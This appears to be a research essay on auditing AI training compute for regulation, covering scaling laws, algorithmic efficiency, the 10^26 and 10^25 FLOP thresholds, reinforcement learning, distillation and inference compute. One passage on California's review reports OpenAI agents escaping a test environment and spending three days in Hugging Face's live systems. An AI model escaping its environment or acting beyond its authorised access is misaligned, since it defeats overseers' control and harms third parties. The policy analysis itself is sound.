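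Lifland gives another reason to monitor total computing instead of individual runs. If a rule delays only the large runs, researchers can keep improving their algorithms in the meantime, and progress may jump when the runs resume. A limit on all research computing would slow that work too. But Lifland also wants to use these disclosures to enforce rules that require companies to get approval before a training run. At a company with a million chips, a 6% error is too large for that, so auditors would also need evidence about individual runs.

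Larsen and Dean also thought the work was urgent. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail. They want companies to start building a process that later regulation could use. Even an imperfect disclosure would let competitors see roughly whether a company was keeping its promise to slow down.

### Cost, secrecy and jurisdiction

Reviewing what AI systems have been doing can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a single hacking incident, in which a group of AI agents left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI models to read them and remained unsure how far to trust the results. An audit of computing would be cheaper because it would mostly involve counting hours. But deciding whether a job advanced capabilities requires looking at what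 it did, and AI classifiers could make mistakes there too.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that low-regret policies should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never materialise. They also want such policies to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. Disclosures alone could plausibly meet the condition on costs and benefits. A voluntary cap would have more difficulty protecting cautious companies, because those that joined would slow down while others carried on.

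Auditing raises confidentiality problems for AI companies and their customers. The proposed log covers research code and datasets, which a developer would not want an auditor to pass on to a competitor. Some customers have contracts under which the AI company keeps no transcripts, so an auditor could count the tokens but not see what they were used for. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that monitoring the network could intrude on users' privacy, but thinks technical safeguards might reduce this risk.

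According to the AI Futures Project, a US agency with the power to compel audits might need a new act of Congress. Abroad, the chips are hard to find and access. The AI Futures Project worries about "dark compute", chips outside the reach of an international agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that states' ability to reach an agreement may depend on whether they can tell if others are complying. Even if an auditor accounted for all of a million declared chips, 8,000 undiscovered chips in a building abroad would be enough for one run of 10^26 FLOP a year.

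## Estimating capability from a correct compute figure

Suppose the auditors have correctly established that Alder used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, that this compute produced the model Alder sells, and that there were no other runs. A regulator who wants to know what the model can do still has to estimate pretraining loss from compute, and then task performance from loss. The first estimate works well as long as the training method stays the same, but developers keep changing their methods. The second estimate is less reliable than the first.

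### From compute to loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the compute that went into training it. In its simplest form:

L = L₀ + a × C^(−γ)

L is the loss and C the training compute. L₀ is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody could predict every next word of a text. Developers train a series of small models, fit the curve to their losses to find L₀, a and γ, and use the fitted curve to plan a much larger run.

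With illustrative values of 1.70 for the floor, 0.15 for γ and 1.86 for the loss at 10^25 FLOP, the part of the loss above the floor is 0.16. Ten times as much compute multiplies that part by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71, which lowers the loss to about 1.81. A 10% error in the compute figure would change the predicted loss by only about 0.002.

However, the constants apply only to one kind of data, one model design and one way of dividing compute between parameters and tokens. By the parameter formula, 10^25 FLOP could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens or one with a trillion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, and the two would probably have different losses. Differences in data are easier to correct for. Researchers have found a regular relationship between the losses of models trained on different datasets with equal compute, and it still held at 20 times the largest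 compute budget used to fit it. But to make such a correction, a regulator would need results from the developer's smaller runs, which a FLOP total doesn't include.

### From loss to performance on tasks

Loss is an average over all the text in a test set. Code that exploits security flaws makes up a tiny part of most text, so a model could become much better at writing it while its loss hardly changed.

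Scores on a particular test also respond unevenly to a better model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with an S-shaped curve, which they fitted to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models):

score = σ(s × (A − D))

A is the model's general capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and that value is 0.5 when capability equals difficulty. The capability scale has no natural unit, but GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

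On average, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability if the method stays the same. With an illustrative s of 5, that raises a score from 1% to 7% on a hard benchmark, from 50% to 87% on a moderate one, and from 95% to 99% on an easy one. A regulator who saw only the rise from 1% to 7% might conclude that the extra compute had achieved little, although the next tenfold increase would raise the score to about 33%.

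Forecasts of task performance have larger errors than forecasts of loss, even under good conditions. Researchers used small models to predict how models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would score on eight benchmarks. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four benchmarks and missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. The researchers knew the full training method, but a regulator with a single compute figure would not.

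Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to forecast how well AI agents would do on benchmarks. Some predict the score directly from an input such as compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, then use it to predict the score. A release date can be a useful input because it carries some information about the methods available at the time, which a FLOP count does not.

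Even a correct benchmark forecast gives only a rough idea of what a model could do in the real world. Ho and colleagues translate capability into a "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their fit, a model trained with ten times the compute can handle tasks about four times as long, and a 10% error in the compute figure changes the predicted time horizon by about 6%.

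A single capability score can also hide what a model is especially good at. In the same data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different things. Birch, part of whose compute went to security tasks, would be a more extreme case. A regulator could estimate its general capability correctly and still miss the skill that made the model dangerous.

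### Working back from test scores to compute

An auditor can run the inference in the other direction and ask how much compute a model with certain scores should have needed. Ho and colleagues relate the two as follows:

A = k × ln C + b, and therefore C = e^((A − b)/k)

Here k sets how much capability extra compute adds, and b reflects the quality of the training method. The auditor would estimate A from the model's benchmark scores, take k and b from other models of about the same age, and compare the resulting C with the declared figure.

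Small errors in capability, A, lead to large errors in estimated compute, C. With the average k of 0.168, overestimating capability by 0.1 units makes the compute look 1.8 times as large as it was. In late 2025 the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other, which corresponds to a factor of 3.3 in compute.

The developer in the earlier example used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9.0 × 10^24. Its model would be about 0.21 units more capable than the declared compute suggests. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, so the developer could explain the whole difference by saying that its methods were eight months ahead. A hundredfold understatement would be harder to explain, because the developer would have to claim a lead of about two and a half years.

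This check can go badly wrong, as it does with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on the capability scale, and GPT-5, released about half a year later, scored 2.65. The formula implies that GPT-5 took 28 times as much compute if methods did not improve, or about 12 times as much if they improved at the average rate over that half year. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning compute may account for some of the gap, but an auditor who relied on the formula would probably have suspected a large hidden pretraining run.

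A surprisingly high score can also come from distillation, or from benchmark questions in the training data. Such a score is a good reason to ask a developer for more records, but poor evidence that the declared figure is false. A low score doesn't rule out underreporting, because the developer may have trained a large model badly.

### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a training method yields per FLOP. Researchers usually measure its growth by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. This is hard to estimate because developers have increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, so a newer model's advantage could come from either.

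Ho and colleagues separate the two using families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family, differences in capability should come from compute, so the slope of capability against compute gives k. They then use k to calculate b for every model in the data and measure how fast b rises among the most capable models of their time. They leave out distilled models, whose capability comes partly from compute used on another model.

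Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta, with four models in each. Starting from each family's k gives a different rate of progress:

| Family | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× | 1.4 years |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× | 1.7 years |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× | 9 months |

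A low k leads to a high rate because better methods must account for more of the progress if extra compute adds little capability. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result because they cannot explain its low k, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. Averaging the three values of k gives a central estimate of about 6× a year. Using the models with the best methods for their time, instead of the most capable ones, gives about 9×, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

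The last column of the table comes from dividing the logarithm of ten by the logarithm of the yearly rate:

t = ln 10 / ln r

The answer varies widely even within the interval for the first LLaMA family. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 FLOP after 3.3 years if efficiency improves 2× per year, after 1.4 years if it improves 5×, and after one year if it improves 10×. The formula also assumes that methods improve equally fast at every scale. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this, and they note that progress could be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21.

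Evidence from 2026 suggests that progress has sped up, but it doesn't give a comparable yearly rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when growth in Epoch's capability index rose by 90%, around the time reasoning models appeared. In an investigation inside Anthropic, described in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. Anthropic redacted details of the causes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from methods and how much from extra compute.

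If methods did account for all of a doubling, capability gains per year at constant compute would be twice as large. That would square the yearly efficiency factor, raising it from 6× to about 35×. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about eight months. This is only a hypothetical upper case, but it's a reason to treat estimates based on models up to 2025 as possibly too low.

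### When a better measurement stops helping

Suppose a regulator has thoroughly tested one model and wants to estimate the capability of another, trained a year later. The regulator knows both compute figures but also has to correct for a year of better methods, and that correction could be anywhere from 2× to 10×. If it uses the geometric mean of that range, about 4.5×, the correction could be wrong by a factor of up to about 2.2 in either direction.

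Errors in the compute figure add to this. If the two errors are independent, they combine roughly like this:

total error factor = e^√(m² + e₁²)

Here m is the logarithm of the factor by which the compute figure could be wrong, and e₁ is the same for the efficiency correction. For models a year apart, the results are:

| The compute figure could be wrong by | The corrected figure could be wrong by a factor of |
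|---|---|
| a factor of 10 | 11.5 |
| a factor of 2 | 2.89 |
| 30% | 2.33 |
| 10% | 2.25 |
| nothing | 2.24 |

Reducing the error in a compute figure from tenfold to twofold makes the regulator's estimate of capability much better. Reducing it further to the European Commission's 30% margin helps a little, and greater accuracy than that barely improves the estimate. If training methods become 5× more efficient each year, a 10% error in compute equals about three weeks of such progress.

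Accurate measurement of compute matters more when the models are close in age, because methods have had less time to change. With the same range of 2× to 10×, a 10% error in compute is as large as the uncertainty about efficiency when the models are about six weeks apart, and a 30% error is as large when they are four months apart. These figures assume that both developers' methods start from the same point and improve at the same pace, a condition that Alder and Birch did not meet.

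A regulator may still want an accurate figure for legal reasons. If a model was trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, a 10% error can determine whether its developer has to notify the Commission, even though a model just below the notification threshold would be almost equally capable.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had been overestimating the compute behind its Claude models. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, he said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI takes on more of the research.

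Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, repeated the claim in a post the same day. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to base shared limits on pretraining loss.

The disclosure is useful because AI companies usually keep such figures secret. But Anthropic gave no totals for individual models and did not fully state its counting rule. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used for synthetic data, any teacher models or discarded runs. In the hypothetical model described earlier, totals under the different counting rules ranged from 7.7 to 28.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a Claude model had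 the same proportions and its total was 9 × 10^25 FLOP under the narrowest rule, its total under the broadest would be about 3.3 × 10^26.

"Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the same post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, while several Opus versions probably used less. Before the disclosure, Nesov had used prices and hardware to estimate 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series. If those models are among the ones McCandlish meant, that estimate was at least three times too high. Nesov now suspects that several of its assumptions were wrong, including the number format and how efficiently the chips ran.

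The disclosure is consistent with the estimates of algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency improves 5× a year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier or 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP two years earlier. The disclosure doesn't narrow those estimates, because nobody outside Anthropic can match a compute figure to a particular model's capability.

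backslashN considers the news very bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some proposals would let countries publish better training methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them for a dangerous model. If a leading model takes less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller clusters become a concern too.

Nesov is less pessimistic and argues that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a hidden project would still need around 10^26 FLOP to match it. Both inputs are guesses, and even if they are right, the figure would fall after another year of progress.

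### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

McCandlish also argued that reliance on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP had already left an important incident outside the scope of regulation. In July 2026, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in which the company had deliberately switched off safety systems. They spent three days inside the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

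He was apparently drawing on a review of California's AI safety laws. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the review in September, after several such escapes. Among other things, he asked state agencies how to make companies report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of an AI system.

SB 53 may have missed the incident mainly because of what it requires developers to report, rather than because of its compute threshold. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a developer must report a loss of control that results in death or injury, theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception against its developer to get around safety controls. CalMatters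 adds that a catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. An attack on another company's servers that injured nobody could fall outside all of these categories, in which case lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made it reportable.

The review's recommendations came out on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout development, and have the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Neither article mentions the 10^26 threshold, so McCandlish is the only source for the claim that the threshold excluded the Hugging Face incident.

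One of the recommendations would use compute reports for a different purpose. Developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could cap that amount. An auditor would then need to know how chips were being used across the whole company, as in the compute allocation disclosures Lifland proposes. The legislature has not yet acted on any of these proposals.

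### Whether a fixed threshold makes sense

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She also argued that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, because scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict performance on tasks.

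Hooker also gave examples of small models that outperform larger ones. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, did better than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens. By the parameter formula, training the Llama model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and training the Falcon model took 3.8 × 10^24, about five times as much.

Erben and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They still defend thresholds because regulators can apply them before a model exists, small developers avoid the cost of regulation, and a developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model.

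The comparison between Llama and Falcon doesn't refute that last argument, since the two models came out about seven months apart and used different methods. Meta would presumably have got a weaker model with less compute. But a law written in one year applies to models trained with the next year's methods, and Hooker's objection is stronger in that case. The defence based on timing is also limited. A regulator can learn before a run begins that it will be large, but the Hugging Face incident suggests that a model can cause trouble during testing, before anyone decides whether to release it.

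*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned in January 2025 that lawmakers were assuming larger pretraining runs would produce the most advanced models, just as companies were turning to other ways of improving them, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Anthropic's disclosure makes that concern more pressing, because its models advanced the frontier without passing California's threshold for frontier models.

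Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones set relative to the models of each period, and would combine compute with other indicators of risk. A threshold that followed each year's largest training runs would direct attention to the most ambitious developers, but it would not keep a constant level of capability under supervision. To do that, the threshold would have to fall as methods improve. At an improvement of 5× a year, it would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about 1.4 years, and to 10^24 in under three.

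### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

IT之家 reports that Anthropic described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended a lower US threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds.

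David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some ideas in a bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) covers his remarks of 30 November, in which he argued that established companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so rules aimed at the most advanced models could protect the companies that make them.

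EconoTimes puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. McCandlish's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, weakened that comparison. If models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold, and a threshold of 10^26 would not cover them.

Sacks's concern about small companies is harder to dismiss. Using 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours on the chips in the earlier example. At roughly $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to price its training run, this would cost about $14 million, compared with about $140 million for 10^26 FLOP. A well-funded start-up could afford the smaller run, and more start-ups will be able to as chips get cheaper.

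Adding a test based on company size could address much of this objection. California's law already has a revenue test, and Anthropic's recommendation applies to large developers. Sacks argues that the draft bill would eventually reach far beyond large developers. Under a revenue test, however, a small company could train a dangerous model without being covered by the rules. The case for accepting that risk was stronger when training a leading model took more compute than a small company could buy.

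Erben and colleagues recommended that the European Commission raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. If the Commission had done so, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen outside the presumption of systemic risk, and it would have had to designate them one at a time on other grounds.

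## Capability gained outside the main training run

A compute threshold counts every training FLOP equally, but reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability with little compute, and distillation can pass on capability that another model acquired with much more. After training ends, a model can also perform better by using more compute per question.

### Reinforcement learning

In 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o and then o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Epoch AI compared the two in a 2025 article written with staff from Google DeepMind. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, which contains competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o further, with less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain it. OpenAI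 has not published which model o1 was built on or how much compute the further training took.

Another 10% of pretraining would have achieved far less. By Ho and colleagues' average, it would add about 0.016 units of capability. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, with a steepness of 5, that raises a score from 48% to about 50%. On the same rough curve, reaching 77% through pretraining alone would take 4.6 times the compute, and the rise on MATH would take 33 times. An auditor with a correct compute total would see it increase by at most a tenth.

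DeepSeek published more detail about R1, which it released in January 2025. It first made a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained base of V3. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them against the known solution. Leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, training then adjusted the likelihood of each answer according to how it compared with the other 15:

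advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If four answers are right and earn 1 and the other twelve earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.58 and becomes less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 101,000 H800 GPU-hours for training R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data, and 41,000 for training R1. The two training figures match the reported use of 512 GPUs for about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model and is 5.3% of the 2.79 million that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for V3.

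During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for V3 after its own post-training. Leaked questions probably don't explain the difference, because on the 2025 exam, written after the models were trained, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 and V3 averaged 3.3.

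R1 improved much less on other tests. On a test of repairs to real software, it scored 49.2% to V3's 42.0%, and on a Chinese factual quiz it did slightly worse than V3. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. The extra 5% of chip-hours doubled one score but changed others much less, and no one could tell from the FLOP total which scores had improved most.

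Chip-hours are also a poor guide to FLOP in this kind of training. R1-Zero's training generated about 5.3 million answers. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, and each token took two operations per active weight to generate and six to train on, the total was about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because this estimate omits attention, which takes more computing in long answers. The estimate is 0.5% of V3's pretraining FLOP, although R1-Zero's training took 3.8% as many chip-hours. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. An auditor who applied the 35% utilisation of V3's pretraining to R1-Zero's chip-hours would get 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about eight times this estimate.

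Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek first disclosed R1's training cost, $294,000, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. Epoch AI's article puts R1's reinforcement learning at a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute, about five times the share that the published hours imply.

### How much compute now goes into reinforcement learning

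Developers have since increased their spending on reinforcement learning. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described that spending as generally small next to pretraining. By January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that scaling reinforcement learning had become the labs' main focus. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at 10% of pretraining compute would have caught up in roughly four to seven months.

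Published figures suggest that only some developers passed that point. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes about nine days of post-training for an openly documented model, but pretraining still took most of the chip-hours. In the pipeline that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) documents, reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 17% of the compute, not counting the compute used to generate data in advance.

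Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models on top of existing ones, is at the other extreme. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor built a later model on an open one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. If the remaining 15% is Moonshot's training, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot, far above the European Commission's one-third limit for companies that modify a model. The 85% includes some further pretraining, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower.

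OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose what share of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a manager at Scale AI, a data company that works for several large developers, says that more than half of the company's training work involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That is a share of one contractor's work, and the share of compute could be very different.

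The European rules already count much of this compute. Epoch AI points out that the rules miss the compute used to build reward models, which score attempts when no simple check exists. But even a total that included all of it would combine two kinds of FLOP with different effects.

Epoch AI argues that reasoning training gives far more capability per FLOP than pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that it gives roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP, because a model may write a million tokens on a long task and learn only whether it succeeded. Both claims can be true if a little information about which methods work is enough to bring out knowledge the model already has. The second claim also suggests that returns will shrink as developers move to longer tasks, so a conversion rate between the two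 kinds of FLOP based on o1 or R1 could soon be wrong.

A breakdown of compute by stage, which *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* recommends for environmental reporting, would be more useful to an auditor than a larger total. If it also listed the kinds of task, an auditor could see, for example, that a developer had spent a third of its compute on finding security flaws, and would know to test the model's ability to find them.

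### Distillation

DeepSeek used distillation to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on answers written by a newer version of R1. The resulting model scored 86.0% on the 2024 AIME. Alibaba's own Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, scored 85.7% and took nearly 60,000 times more training compute, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026).

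Wani and colleagues get this ratio by dividing 5.08 × 10^25 FLOP for the large model by 8.51 × 10^20 FLOP for the small one. The second number covers only generating the teacher's text and training the student on it. It leaves out the student's pretraining on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.73 × 10^24 FLOP. They list that figure as the training compute for the ordinary Qwen3-8B and conclude that distillation is over 2,000 times more efficient than training such a model from scratch. But DeepSeek's version started from a model that Alibaba had already pretrained using that much compute. The ratio also leaves out the teacher's training, which Wani and colleagues put at 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

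The figure for the large model is too high. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 22 billion parameters for each token, but the calculation includes all 235 billion. With the active parameters only, the formula gives:

6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 4.75 × 10^24 FLOP

The table shows how many times more compute the large model took under each way of counting.

| Counted for the small model | FLOP | Large model, all parameters | Large model, active parameters |
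|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 8.5 × 10^20 | 59,700 | 5,600 |
| Distillation and the student's pretraining | 1.73 × 10^24 | 29 | 2.7 |
| The same, plus the teacher's training | 6.93 × 10^24 | 7.3 | 0.69 |

With everything included and the large model counted correctly, the small model took about 1.5 times as much compute as the large one. The teacher's figure may be too high, since DeepSeek's published hours suggest about 3.5 × 10^24 for the original R1. With that figure, the ratio is 0.9, so the two models took roughly the same amount of compute.

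The estimate for the distillation step contains further errors, but they happen to cancel. Wani and colleagues assume 750 tokens per sample and a single pass through the data, whereas DeepSeek's data for its earlier distilled models averaged 5,355 tokens per sample, and the students were trained on it for two or three passes. But Wani and colleagues also count all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters, when only about 37 billion are active. Correcting these errors gives 7 to 9 × 10^20 FLOP, close to their figure. DeepSeek also discarded wrong answers, so the teacher generated more text than the students were trained on, but even ten times as much generated text would hardly change the lower two rows of the table.

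The match in performance on the AIME also did not extend to GPQA Diamond, where the small model scored 61.1% and the large one 71.1%. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so a gap of 0.3 percentage points on it is not meaningful. Alibaba's own version of Qwen3-8B had already scored 76% on the AIME and 62% on GPQA Diamond, so DeepSeek's version was ten points better on the AIME and no better on GPQA Diamond.

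Ten points is still a large gain for so little compute. The distillation added about 0.05% to the compute Alibaba had used, so DeepSeek would be far below the one-third limit. The Commission's count for the finished model would be about 1.73 × 10^24 FLOP, and the broader count Casper and colleagues propose would be four times that.

Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would show how much compute went into the teacher, but not how much the student learned from it. DeepSeek used the original R1 to teach six students with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and a full count would add the same amount to each student's total. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on simple tasks of varying length. It estimates that the smallest could typically add lists of about 26 numbers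 and the largest lists of about 364.

An auditor would learn more from the teacher model's name and the number of tokens it wrote, but a developer may not always know these. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3's pretraining, but some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may have learned from those models indirectly, and no developer could give a FLOP figure for that.

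A student model trained on a teacher model's reasoning also learns to write long answers. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same questions with and without reasoning, then trained students on each set. A student with 3 billion parameters trained on the reasoning did slightly better on open-ended mathematics than one with 14 billion trained on the short answers. But the answers with reasoning were 5 to 20 times longer, so training and running the student took more compute. When they compared students at equal compute, training on short answers worked as well or better in most cases. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks and for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

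### Inference compute

A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, or 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token for R1. Writing out its reasoning lets a model split a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, using about 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP, and solved 61.8%. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

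Users can also have a model try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If its attempts were independent, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time would have an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 99.9% chance in 64. Real gains are usually smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If half of the problems in a test are beyond the model's ability, it can't score above 50% however many attempts it makes.

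The user also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy if the task is to break into a computer system, since the attack either works or doesn't. On a mathematics problem without a known answer, the user can take the model's most common answer. Doing so raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% with no change to its weights. For GPT-4o, taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because the right answer was rarely the most common one.

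Developers now offer this choice as an "effort" setting. On Cursor's own coding benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 59.2% at its default setting and 64.3% at a higher one. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% at its default and 64.8% at its maximum. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, ahead of both other models at their default settings and behind both at their higher ones. Each model's training compute was the same at every setting, so nobody could have determined which model was best from even a perfect audit of that compute.

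Tools can also change what a model can do without further training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models use outside tools and databases and makes them much better at coding. A capability score therefore applies to a set of weights used with a particular computing budget, number of attempts and selection of tools.

The extra computing can be cheap for a single user. A thousand attempts by R1 at a problem of average length would take about 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP. If the chips ran as inefficiently as in the estimate for R1-Zero, this would take about four chip-hours and cost about $8, at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek uses to calculate its own costs. An attacker with one valuable target could afford that, even though a company could not afford it for every customer's question.

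Adding inference compute to the training total would not fix the audit. Laber and colleagues point out that training uses compute once, whereas inference uses more with every question. A weak model with a hundred million users might therefore have a larger combined total than a strong model that a few people use for long, difficult tasks. Most inference also happens after the developer has filed its report.

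*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's AI Act and the revoked American executive order both set thresholds for training and do not mention inference. It argues that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26, but these figures are illustrative, not measured.

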